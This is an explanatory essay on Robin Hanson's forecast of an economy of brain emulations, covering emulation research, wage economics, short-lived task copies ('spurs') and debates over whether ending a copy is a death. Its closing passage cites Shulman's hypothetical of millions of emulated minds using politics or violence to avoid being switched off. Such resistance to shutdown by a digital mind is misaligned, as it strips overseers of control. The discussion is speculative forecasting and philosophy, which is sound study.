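# Spurs, partial emulations and mind pruning in an economy of brain emulations

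## Brain emulations and the economy they would create

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think, remember and work as that person would. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls such a model an "em", and discussions of an economy of copied minds usually start with his work. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people learned to move their minds into computers before they learned to build machines of human intelligence. He expected wages to fall, copies to multiply quickly, and Darwinian selection to start acting again on human values. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded this into a book-length forecast that covers topics from the cooling of em cities to em marriage and law.

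Hanson defines an em as a signal-processing device that closely mimics the signals of a particular human brain, and so has that human's mental habits and style. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, based on a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. An emulation does so by reproducing, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, the internal causes of those outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary may catch the writer's style, but asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for Hanson's subject because the employers he describes would tamper with an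 em's inner workings, which a mere simulation lacks.

### Making an em

Brain emulation would require scans, cell models and fast computers. To scan a brain at the finest detail, researchers today fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. This process destroys the brain, and Hanson expects the first human scans to do the same. He expects the first subjects to be people at the peak of their careers, and later scanning to focus on young people, who learn better.

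A scan shows which neurons connect to which, but little about how strongly one cell drives another or how readily each one fires. The builders therefore also need cell models, which are equations that calculate the activity of each type of neuron from its anatomy, and computers that can solve those equations for tens of billions of neurons at once. Hanson thinks scanning, cell models or computers could be the last to arrive. If computers come last, he expects people to see the change coming and many to take part, but if cell models come last, he expects it to be a surprise and to start from a narrow base.

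Once the model runs, its owner can copy it, save it and change its speed. Copying an em into blank hardware gives a second em with the same memories and habits, and the two diverge from that moment on. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time, meaning time as the em experiences it. A "kilo-em" runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, so it lives through almost three subjective years in one calendar day. Hanson also estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human brain to at least a million times faster.

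### What Hanson assumes

Hanson supposes that emulations are cheap and applies standard results from economics and other sciences to the resulting world. Where he has to fix a detail, he chooses the value that seems most likely, or the simplest one that lets the analysis continue. Most consequentially, he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He grants that governments could limit the number of copies, but thinks this would need strong global coordination, and surveillance that would be hard to maintain.

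Hanson's other assumption is that engineers will copy brains before they understand the brain's larger design, just as they can copy a machine without understanding it if they know how each part behaves. People could then run an em but could not usefully redesign one. He allows a limited set of "tweaks", small changes to settings that leave the brain's structure in place. He considers it unlikely that ems would lose any large human capacity altogether.

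Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% whether or not they hold, according to figures quoted in *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex. If the analysis were worthless whenever the assumptions fail, those figures would fit about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, though Hanson states only lower bounds. The reviewer admires the book but thinks it overstates the case for long-range forecasting. Hanson's best precedent for a forecast of this scope is a list of predictions that the engineer John Watkins published in 1900, and the reviewer counts only eight of the 28 as even somewhat correct.

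### Why copying drives wages toward the cost of hardware

In the present economy, a shortage of good programmers can last for years because it takes decades to raise and train another one. An em economy would not have this delay, because a trained programmer could be copied. Suppose running an em for one subjective hour costs *c*, including hardware rent, energy and cooling, and the em can earn a wage *w* for that hour. While *w* exceeds *c*, whoever makes one more copy gains the difference. People therefore keep making copies, the extra copies compete for the same work, and *w* falls until it no longer exceeds *c*.

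Wages could fall to little more than the cost of running an em even though most people would refuse to work for that. Employers need only a few able workers who accept the terms, since each can be copied to fill any number of posts, and the ems who refuse end up with few copies. A single outstanding worker could hold out for high wages if nobody else came close, but Hanson expects competition among the people scanned to prevent this. By the time about 1,000 people have become ems that compete for jobs, and about 1,000 useful tweaks exist, he expects almost all wages to lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. He calls each set of copies descended from one scanned person a clan, and expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages.

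A third possible brake is growth. More workers make the economy larger, and a larger economy needs more workers, which is how past automation ended up raising pay. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that this pattern may fail for a technology that can replace people in every task, because displaced workers would have no better work to move to. Hanson adds that factories in his scenario produce labour as fast as any other capital, so the number of ems can rise as quickly as demand for them. After a conversation with Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that he accepted that cheap machines that are near-perfect substitutes for human workers would push wages down to subsistence for humans and machines alike.

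For ems, subsistence would mean scarce running time rather than hunger or illness, and virtual reality could give them pleasant surroundings at little expense. Biological humans would not necessarily be poor. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that all humans would have to retire but that collectively they would be rich, and get richer fast.

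That is why small savings on a mind would matter so much. Hanson imagines ems working perhaps twelve hours of a subjective day. The hardware must also run the em for the other twelve, so an hour of work must bring in at least 2*c* to keep a continuing em in existence. Slowing the em down does not help, because cost is roughly proportional to speed, so a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed. A firm that wants cheaper work therefore has three options. It can cut the hours spent off the job by using what Hanson calls spurs, copies that exist for one short task. It can get more from each working hour by tweaking the em. It can also reduce the computation that an hour of thought requires by removing unneeded brain regions.

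If engineers could remove a fifth of an em's computation without harming its work, they would save between 5% and 20% of its wage, assuming the wage is between *c* and 4*c*. Employers today cannot save money by hiring people who lack the brain regions a job doesn't use. In a competitive market, a clan that didn't prune its ems would lose contracts to rivals that did.

Hanson assumes that wages are low, which gives everyone a strong motive to trim minds, but also that the brain is too poorly understood for anyone to trim them far. How much of a person survives in his scenario depends on how long that limit lasts.

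### Where the research stands

Wiring diagrams are the most advanced part of brain emulation research. Researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and in the fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece has about the same volume, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping a neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, but images of a whole human brain would still fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

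Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them. Nobody has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Nobody can reliably infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and connections either, and models of mammal brains would depend on that inference, because recording a whole mammal brain may stay out of reach. Models also mostly leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how circuits respond. Cell models therefore look the most likely of Hanson's three technologies to come last, and he expects the change to surprise people if they do.

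Most of the news in 2026 concerned flies. In June, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map joining an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, with about 160,000 neurons in total, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes a matching map of a male, published in September, with more than 166,000 neurons. The startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. It plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. However, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had released code only for the brain model, which came from a 2024 paper, and not for the new part that connected the brain to the body.

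The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* how much that 2024 model leaves out. It gives every neuron the same electrical properties and sets the strength of each connection by counting synapses and multiplying by a single constant. Even so, activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons set off simple feeding behaviour. The video clips that followed the September map, of virtual flies playing computer games, are weaker evidence, because in most of those whose code Mineault could find, a trained program produced the behaviour and the fly's wiring was irrelevant. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

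Lifelike behaviour can be misleading, as an experiment at the University of Washington shows. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two. The simulated animal walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network supplied what the worm's wiring could not. This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge an emulation by watching it, and it will be a bigger problem with an em that can talk.

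The outlook for mammals has improved, though it was poor to begin with. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that checking a full map of a mouse brain by hand would cost $7 to $21 billion. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 status report, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new methods could produce the whole map for about $100 million in five years. He finds it plausible that people now alive will see a human brain running on a computer within decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* presents much the same view, and both come from people who work in the field and want it to succeed. Other projects with similar names have different aims. The Stanford Digital Brain Project, which Natalia Mesa described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), will train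 an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people. Such scans cannot pick out single neurons, so the result would be a simulation in the sense above.

### Ems and artificial intelligence

Hanson assumed that AI built without copying brains would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. He explained in a talk on *The Age of Em* that researchers with twenty years in the field typically told him it had come 5 to 10% of the way in that time, which implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. As of late 2026, that estimate looks badly wrong. AI systems already do skilled work, including programming, that his scenario leaves to ems, while even supporters of human emulation estimate that it is decades away. If ems arrived after cheap human-level AI, a better substitute would undercut them, as ems undercut biological humans in Hanson's scenario. His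 forecast is best read as conditional, describing what competition would do to human-like minds if they were the cheapest capable workers available.

### The question about minds

An ordinary person is usually a single subject who experiences perceptions, memories, feelings and plans together, and these guide one course of action. A complete and accurate em, if it is conscious, would presumably be the same. The em economy might last only a year or two, but ems running at a thousand times human speed would experience one or two thousand years in that time. Throughout, employers would have reason to end copies early, rewind them, change what they want, cut away regions of their brains and join copies together. Which of these operations would leave an integrated conscious mind?

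## Copies made for one short task

Making a copy and ending it early is the simplest of these operations because it requires no understanding of how the brain is organised. In his Singularity Summit talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) asked his audience to treat each em as a closed box that people can run or not run, but cannot take apart or combine with another. Even under that restriction, copying would change most of working life.

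Suppose an em who works as a contract lawyer has just woken up. An operator makes a copy of her, called a spur, which remembers agreeing to be copied for this job. The spur reads a contract, marks the risky clauses and writes a report. After about an hour, the operator ends the spur or moves it to hardware that runs it very slowly. The original lawyer receives the report but has no memory of reading the contract.

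Hanson's estimates of a spur's lifespan vary. On the website for *The Age of Em*, he describes copies made at the start of a workday and ended or retired by its close, and says many of their tasks take a subjective hour. In the book's *Introduction* the task takes several hours, and in his 2012 talk it takes an hour or perhaps a day. He is firmer in expecting spurs to do most em work and to make up most of the ems running at any moment. Spurs would deal mainly with one another, and the default view of a shared virtual space would leave them out, though other ems could ask to see them.

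Retirement is expensive for a mind that has worked for only an hour, though it sounds kinder than ending the spur. Hanson suggested running retired ems at a thousandth of their working speed, which costs very little per calendar day. A subjective hour still costs the same at that speed, so a spur that works for one hour and then has one subjective day of retirement costs 25*c* in total, where *c* is again the cost of one subjective hour. Slowing the spur spreads this cost over time, and its old colleagues would live through almost three years during that one day. Interest on savings and falling hardware prices, both of which Hanson expects, would reduce the cost if it were spread over a long enough period. Even so, a firm competing on cost would have a strong reason to end its spurs, or to retire them at speeds so low that they would experience almost nothing.

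### Where the saving comes from

Hanson says that spurs cut costs by "a factor of two or three". He gives this range in a chapter summary without the steps behind it. A simple illustrative calculation, not Hanson's own, produces the same range.

Suppose a continuing copy runs for 24 hours a day and works for *W* of them. Each day its employer also makes *n* spurs, each of which works for *h* hours and then ends. The employer pays for 24 + *nh* hours of running time and gets *W* + *nh* hours of work, so an hour of work costs:

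*c* × (24 + *nh*) / (*W* + *nh*)

| Spurs per day (*n*) | Cost per working hour if *W* = *h* = 8 | Cost per working hour if *W* = *h* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0*c* | 2.0*c* |
| 1 | 2.0*c* | 1.5*c* |
| 3 | 1.5*c* | 1.25*c* |
| 10 | about 1.2*c* | about 1.1*c* |
| 100 | about 1.02*c* | about 1.01*c* |

The continuing copy needs a fixed amount of sleep and leisure each day. Spurs add hours of work without adding to that amount, so each hour of work requires less rest. The saving depends only on the total number of spur hours, so eighty one-hour spurs save as much as ten eight-hour spurs.

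The cost never falls below *c*, however many spurs the employer adds. Spurs can therefore cut the cost by a factor of at most 24/*W*, which is three for an em that would otherwise work eight hours a day and two for one that would work the twelve hours Hanson imagines. His range matches what employers would save if they used spurs for nearly everything.

Hanson's claim that most ems are spurs fits the same arithmetic. If all ems run at the same speed, spurs outnumber continuing copies once *nh* passes 24. At that point, for the eight-hour worker, spurs do three-quarters of the work and the cost of an hour's work has halved from 3*c* to 1.5*c*.

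The formula leaves out the time a spur needs to read its instructions and write up its results. If an hour-long spur spent fifteen minutes on these tasks, an hour of useful work would cost at least about 1.33*c*. The formula also leaves out security. Hanson expects most ems to fear mind theft, in which a thief copies an em and tortures it, sells its secrets or puts it to work. A clan that runs a thousand spurs on rented hardware gives thieves a thousand more targets.

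### Fatigue and the one-hour task

Short spurs save no more than long ones in this calculation, so Hanson's reason for expecting tasks of about an hour is fatigue. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, he writes that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. After an hour a worker has lost 6% and needs six minutes of rest. Breaks therefore take up roughly a tenth of the working day, and Hanson thinks workers should not go much more than an hour or two without one. If a task ends when a break would be due, the firm can end the spur instead of running it through the break.

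This saving is small. A spur that stayed on all day would rest for six of every 66 minutes, so its useful work would cost about 1.1*c* an hour instead of *c*. Starting a fresh copy each hour beats that only if the extra briefing and reporting take less than about five and a half minutes. They might take less than that for a plumber sent to fix a leaking tap. They would probably take longer for a lawyer in the middle of a complicated dispute, so her firm would do better to let one spur work all day and take breaks.

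Hanson's rates are also less certain than they look. He cites Trougakos and Hideg (2009) and Alvanchi and colleagues (2012) for them, but does not explain in the passage what kind of work the rates describe. They also cannot hold for long periods, because a steady loss of 0.1% a minute would bring performance to zero in under seventeen hours.

Two other articles on mental fatigue support the direction of the effect, but neither gives a rate per minute. *Mental Fatigue* (2023), an article for young readers from Frontiers, says laboratory studies have found that mentally tired people think less well and perform worse physically. Scientists are not sure why, but one region at the front of the brain becomes less active, which may make people less willing to put in effort. *Thinking too hard can make you tired, scientists say* (Millson, 2022) describes an analysis of the brain's chemistry which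 found that too much mental work made decisions harder.

The cause of fatigue would matter to an em's employer, because if tired people can still think well but no longer want to, a change to motivation might keep a spur working for much longer than an hour. Hanson's hour is best read as a rough guess at a convenient task length. Even if the guess were wrong, employers would still make the larger saving, which comes from not paying for sleep and leisure.

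### Rested copies and remembered holidays

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes ways to take the idea further. In one example, a surgeon performs five operations a day and does not need to remember one day's work on the next. The hospital lets the em sleep for one full night and saves its state. It then runs a copy from that state until the copy is tired and has finished its current operation, deletes it, and starts another from the same state. The em never needs another night's sleep. Since there is no continuing copy to support, the cost of an hour's work falls almost to *c*.

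The saved surgeon would always wake on the same morning, and would need to be told about every patient and colleague it had met since. Its skills might go out of date more slowly than its knowledge of recent events. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson estimates that ems running at typical speeds would need little retraining over a subjective career of a century, because the world would change slowly relative to their subjective time. The hospital would mainly lose what the surgeon could have learned from operating.

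Alexander also imagines a firm that gives one "trunk" em a holiday every day. Each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every worker remembers a life of constant holidays and starts the day cheerful, while 99.9% of the firm's ems are at work at any moment. Working twenty-four hours without a break conflicts with Hanson's fatigue rates, but the firm could avoid this by replacing the copies with a thousand fresh ones every hour.

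Hanson's TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* gives a similar example of a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day. Each morning, a thousand copies of him each start a two-hour job. When they finish, all but one end, and the survivor has the rest of the day to himself. After twenty years, he remembers 14,600 hours of plumbing, but his copies have done 14.6 million.

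By the formula above, the plumber's work costs about 1.01*c* an hour, because the clan pays for 2,022 hours of running time to get 2,000 hours of work. If he worked two hours a day without making copies, it would cost 12*c* an hour. He can afford his leisure only because its cost is spread over the work of many copies who have no leisure.

An em could also take a week's holiday at a thousand times normal speed, as Alexander suggests, and be back at its desk ten minutes later. This shortens the wait for colleagues but saves no money, because 168 subjective hours cost 168*c* at any speed. An employer who wants to give workers the memory of a holiday cheaply has to let one em take it and then copy that em.

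### What the continuing copy fails to learn

Hanson accepts that spurs give up the chance to learn from their tasks. On the plumber's schedule, the continuing copy keeps one in every thousand hours of experience. For routine work this may matter little, because a thousand copies mending similar taps would learn much the same things, and the continuing copy would remember them. The loss matters more when a single copy meets a rare fault. That copy can describe the fault and the repair in a report, but practical skill is hard to write down and would vanish with the copy unless engineers found a way to merge its memories into the continuing em.

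Firms could make up for some of this by separating training from production. Hanson expects one em to prepare for a job and then split into the many copies that do it. Firms would want productivity to vary a lot among trainees, presumably so that they could copy the best, and little among finished workers. Training would be well worth the time at this scale. If an hour of practice made an em just 0.01% more productive, its copies would make up for that hour after 10,000 hours of combined work, which takes the thousand plumbers five days. A large clan would therefore give its most instructive tasks to continuing copies and leave the repetitive ones to spurs.

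Forgetting might even have some value. Hanson argues that minds grow less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, and he told MIT IDE that a continuing em would have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. Dull work that teaches an em nothing would use up part of that century. If spurs do the work instead, the time they spend on it doesn't age the em they were copied from.

Spurs can still suit a job with a long history, because each one starts with everything the em knew that morning, including twenty years of background on a client. They work less well when somebody later needs knowledge that built up during the task. Hanson describes a software developer who works around this. She designs the main modules of a large program and how they fit together, then splits into copies that each take one module, and those copies split again to write its parts. As each part passes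 its tests, most of the copies end and one remains to test the larger piece, until a single developer is left with the whole system. Each copy knows the overall plan because the developer made it before she split. The last developer remembers only her own line of work, so to understand a choice another copy made deep in some module, she has to rely on that copy's notes.

Copying suits managers less well, because their work consists of keeping track of what other people are doing. Hanson's example is a firm of 341 people in which every boss supervises four others. He would replace the top 21 bosses with one em running 21 times as fast. That em would need fewer meetings, because it would be doing the jobs of most of the people each boss used to meet. The hardware would cost about the same as running 21 separate ems, but all the knowledge would be in one memory.

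Keeping the work in a single memory costs more because the fast boss still needs sleep and leisure. Each hour of his work costs 2*c* or 3*c*, while a spur's costs little more than *c*. Employers would therefore have reason to break jobs into pieces that a spur could finish, even where the pieces fit together badly. Some jobs that need a long memory today might survive only in a worse form, much as call centres pass a customer from one agent to the next.

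Friendships have the same problem. If two ems become close and one is a spur, the other will soon be left with copies of the friend who don't remember the friendship. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams together, so that colleagues, friends and lovers start together and end or retire together. This protects relationships within a team, but a patient, pupil or customer outside it would still have to explain everything again to a new copy of the same person.

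### Work that depends on forgetting

Some employers would choose a spur because it will forget what it learns. An accountant who finds a trade secret while checking a company's books cannot unlearn it, so the company has reason to limit what the accountant sees. A spur could read everything, give its verdict and end. Hanson expects ems to use spurs this way in auditing, counselling and law enforcement. In his example, police spurs study private information and report only the violations they find. Rulers could also put spurs in positions of high trust.

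The secret is safe only if the spur ends, because a retired spur still knows what it read. Someone would have to seal it off from everyone else for as long as it ran. Searches would also become very cheap, since an hour of a spur's time costs little more than its hardware, so the police might routinely search everybody. Whether people would have more privacy than they do today would depend on who decides what counts as a violation and who checks that the spur reported nothing else.

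Counselling is a less obvious use for spurs, which would suit a single difficult conversation better than months of therapy. A client might be more willing to confess something to a listener who will not remember it, but a counsellor who forgets every session must hear the client's history again each time.

Hanson's most elaborate use of forgetting is the "safe", a sealed computing environment that lets out only one bit of information, a yes or a no. In *Bits Of Secrets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, someone (Ann) wants to persuade an associate (Bob) to stay away from a party without telling him the reason, which is that his ex will be there. Each makes a spur, and an operator puts both spurs into the safe. Ann's spur tells Bob's spur the secret and answers its questions. Bob's spur then sends out a yes if it thinks Bob should stay away, or a no if not, and both spurs end. If the answer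 is yes, Bob learns that someone with his own judgement heard the reason and agreed with it, but he does not learn the reason.

In his TED talk, Hanson gives the example of a speaker who says the country must invade Iraq but cannot reveal his reasons. A copy of the listener could go into the safe, hear the reasons and report whether they justified war. Voters today have to trust officials or demand that they publish the intelligence. The safe would give them a third choice, and Hanson expects rulers to use it to reassure wary citizens.

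The method has weaknesses. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but answers to twenty different questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, so Ann would have to limit how often Bob used the safe. The timing of the answer could also reveal information unless the safe released it at a fixed moment. Bob learns only that the evidence inside the safe persuaded a copy of him. His spur cannot leave to check whether Ann's documents are genuine, and a forgery good enough to fool Bob would fool his spur too.

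The spurs might also distrust the safe. Hanson expects ems to suspect that unusual experiences are simulations designed to test their loyalty or extract their secrets, and a spur told to reveal a secret in a sealed room would have good reason to suspect this. He thinks such suspicions would make ems especially loyal, but they could equally lead Ann's spur to keep quiet.

All these arrangements rely on spurs serving people who will outlive them. The threat of prison cannot deter a police spur with an hour to live, though the spur also has no time to spend a bribe. Hanson proposes holding clans legally responsible for what their members do, and expects clans to police their members to protect their reputations. A spur that cares about its clan would then still have a reason to behave well.

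### A whole mind with a short future

A spur has every mental faculty of the em it was copied from. For the hour it runs, its perceptions, memories, feelings and plans are as integrated as those of the copy that continues. It can be bored by a contract, proud of a report or fond of a colleague, and it can have an opinion about its own ending, which may or may not be a death. Even if a firm staffed its offices entirely with spurs that each ran for an hour, every worker would have a complete human mind.

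Spurs can save only so much because each is a complete copy of a brain. The lawyer's spur needs language, reasoning and a memory of contract law, but its hardware also runs whatever lets the lawyer recognise her mother's face and plan for her old age. A firm that uses spurs can stop paying for sleep and holidays, but each hour of work still costs *c* because it requires running the whole brain.

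## Ending a copy and starting again from a saved state

At the end of its hour, the lawyer's spur hands in a report and the operator stops it. Hanson expects ems to find this unremarkable and to think of an ended spur as a part of themselves that they chose not to remember. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers how convenient it would be to copy an em and turn the copy off later. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes this as "in a sense killing a person".

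People who argue about ending a spur are often answering different questions. One may be asking whether the spur dies, another whether it has reason to mind, and another whether the consent it remembers giving binds it. Someone could think that the spur dies but loses almost nothing, or that it loses a great deal but must still keep its promise.

### The forgotten party

Hanson compares ending a spur to a night of heavy drinking, after which someone wakes up with no memory of anything that happened at a party after ten o'clock. Nobody will ever recall what that person thought and felt later that night, but few people would call the loss a death. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) credits the comparison to Hanson and applies it to an em whose operator deletes it and replaces it with a copy from the night before. Shulman argues that people who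 care mainly about psychological similarity might think this no worse than waking up after such a party.

An amnestic drug makes a better comparison than alcohol. *Some Experiments I'd Like Someone To Try With An Amnestic* describes a drug used in routine surgery, probably a benzodiazepine like Valium. People who take it act fairly normally for a while and later remember nothing. If the drug left her judgement intact, a human lawyer could take it, spend an hour reading a contract, and later have her own report on it but no memory of that hour. An em lawyer who used a spur would be in much the same position.

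At the end of the hour, the drugged lawyer goes on living with the same brain that read the contract, so she keeps anything the drug fails to erase, such as tiredness or irritation with the other side's solicitor. By contrast, the spur ends, and nothing from its last state carries forward except its report.

An em could hardly object to another program taking over the spur's hardware, since ems would routinely change machines without thinking of each move as a death. It could object that the original lawyer is awake in the next room while the spur works, so the survivor is plainly somebody else. But suppose the operator paused the original for that hour, then ended the spur and restarted the original. She would notice a gap in her day, just as the drugged lawyer does. If the spur dies when the original is awake, it is hard to see how pausing the original could save it.

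The remaining difference is the break in the chain of causes. The drugged lawyer can sensibly dread her noon headache because the person who has it will have developed directly out of the person now reading the contract. No one at noon will have developed out of the spur in this way. If the spur looks forward to anything, it must be the other lawyer's afternoon. The party comparison therefore shows that a person can lose all memory of an hour without dying, but not that a spur loses only that memory.

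### Whether the spur dies

One can deny that the spur dies by saying that a person is a pattern. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay in favour of preserving brains so that later generations can scan them, places the self in the unique pattern of a brain's neural circuitry, which holds its memories, skills and personality. On this view, ending the spur destroys very little, because the original emulation is still running with the same pattern, except for the changes from the spur's one hour.

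The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Exolymph (2016), takes a position in between. He thinks murder involves destroying something that nobody could ever recover or clone. If there were ten copies of an AI program, deleting five of them would seem to him "at most like assault". He was explaining why he doubts that a computer could fully copy a brain, not judging the treatment of ems. His ten copies are also presumably interchangeable, unlike spurs. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a forum post, discusses copies that never diverge because they run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, whereas a spur diverges as soon as it starts reading its own instructions.

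The British philosopher Derek Parfit analyzed a situation almost identical to a spur's in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his basic case, a machine on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. In a version called the branch-line case, a newer scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so that he will die within a few days. Before then, he can talk to his replica on Mars, who will love his family and finish his book.

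Most people's first reaction is that the traveller is about to die and somebody else will take over his life. Parfit accepted that description but argued that the traveller's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival. In his view, what matters is Relation R, whose definition Shulman quotes as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between having an experience and remembering it, or forming a plan and carrying it out. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of those links. Both the traveller on Earth and the replica on Mars are psychologically connected to and continuous with the man who walked into the scanner.

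A spur is in the traveller's position, but with an hour left to live instead of a few days. If Parfit is right, the spur does die, in the ordinary sense that one particular subject ends, but whether it dies matters much less than it seems to.

Parfit also compared being on the branch line to taking certain sleeping pills, which leave a person awake for an hour but erase the memory of the second half. When he took such pills himself, he could not count on remembering a decision he made during that half-hour, so he had to write to himself as though to somebody else. He once found such a letter under his razor. Parfit thought the comparison should make the branch line less alarming, though a reader could equally conclude that the pills should alarm us more.

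### Whether the spur has reason to mind

Even people who would step into Parfit's scanner might object to being a spur. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers questioned accepted or leaned toward the view that a traveller survives when a machine destroys the body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Shulman points out that the question covered only a person's "descendants", the later people who develop from that person's present state, and not what he calls copy-siblings, who share an ancestor but have since diverged. The replica on Mars is a descendant of the man who entered the scanner, but the continuing lawyer is only the spur's sibling and remembers nothing the spur has thought since nine o'clock.

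The American philosopher David Lewis defended a view that makes the spur's ending look worse. He argued that if a person is going to split, two people were there all along and shared everything up to the split, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view the spur is as old as the lawyer, so it dies at the end of its hour after living for decades. Parfit pressed him on the case where one of the two dies soon after the split. Lewis replied in 1983 that the two could not have had separate wishes while they shared their thoughts. They could only wish "let us survive", and he allowed that this wish might come true if only one of them lived.

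That answer works only until the copy is made at nine o'clock. After that, the spur can wish that it should itself go on, and the other lawyer's survival will not satisfy that wish. But the other lawyer will see to many of the spur's other wishes, such as that its daughter have a mother next year or that its client win the case. A spur therefore has reason to mind its ending to the extent that it wants to be the one who goes on.

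How long the spur runs also matters. In an hour it will form few attachments that the continuing copy doesn't share. A spur that ran for a year might fall in love, learn a trade and change its mind about religion, and all of that would end with it. The comparison with a forgotten evening works best for the short tasks Hanson describes and gets steadily weaker as tasks get longer. There is no clear point at which ending a spur becomes more like losing a life than forgetting an evening, and an employer would have no reason to look for one.

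### Whether earlier consent binds the spur

Hanson's answer to these worries relies heavily on agreement. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he notes that ems can accept the "terms" of a copy's life before anyone makes the copy, including that it starts with certain resources and that its life ends when it can no longer pay to live. A commenter there argued that this consent is stronger than a parent's, since copying a grown mind intrudes less than forcing a child to live as a dependant for years. Another replied that nobody suffers from never existing, and objected to making ems carelessly when their lives are known to be bad.

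The comparison with parents favours copying in one respect, because a spur, unlike a child, remembers agreeing to the arrangement. It counts against copying in another, because having a child does not give parents the right to end its life on a date they chose beforehand.

People today make promises of both sorts. A patient who signs a consent form can still call off the operation on the way to the theatre, but a soldier who volunteers cannot leave once the fighting starts. Employers of spurs would want the soldier's rule because the alternative could be expensive. Suppose a firm let any spur change its mind and gave each one that did one subjective year of retirement, which costs about 8,766*c*, where *c* is again the cost of running an em for a subjective hour. If one spur in a hundred refused to end, the firm would pay about 88*c* in retirement for every hour-long spur it made. To keep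 this below a tenth of *c* per spur, fewer than about one spur in 88,000 could refuse.

There are also reasons to doubt how much the lawyer's consent is worth. Two people will remember giving it, but only one of them will collect the fee and go on living. She has no experience to guide her either, because no continuing em remembers being a spur that ended. Hanson's plumber would have agreed to this 7,300 times in twenty years and would remember being the survivor every time, so the arrangement would seem perfectly safe to him.

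Consent is easiest to get from people who think of their copies as strangers. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argued that such egoists would agree to copying with hardly any assurance about the copy's fate, and that one could probably find many of them today. They would make poor workers, however, because a firm needs people who accept the copy's ending both before and after the copying. An egoist's copy is also an egoist, so on waking as a spur it would care about its own survival and regard the original as the stranger.

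### Copying only people at ease with ending

A firm could look for people willing to end this way by making a spur from each candidate, letting it work for an hour, and watching whether it ended calmly. As with low wages, a few willing people would be enough. Hanson expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but thinks a competitive market would need far less of it than a society built on devotion to a group.

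The effect on the em population could still be large. Hanson's 1994 essay predicts that evolved values would lead most uploads to "value life even when life is hard or short". An em that welcomes an hour of life and makes no trouble at the end of it will have many copies. Eventually, nearly every em would say that ending a spur is like forgetting a party. That would be weak evidence that the comparison is right, because ems who disagreed would have left few copies. Selection would also equally favor an em that doesn't believe it is dying and one that believes it and doesn't care.

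Spurs are the easy case because they know from the start that they have only an hour. Shulman (2008), in *“Evicting” Brain Emulations*, raised the harder case of ems that expected to go on living. In his example, a server farm holds millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of a programmer named Bob, who know the new language, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can't pay their rent, so the owner will switch them off. Shulman asked whether a tightly knit group of millions would submit to what he called genocide, or would use politics and violence to get enough money to live. Nearly every other em would expect the same fate in time, so the Alices would have many possible allies.

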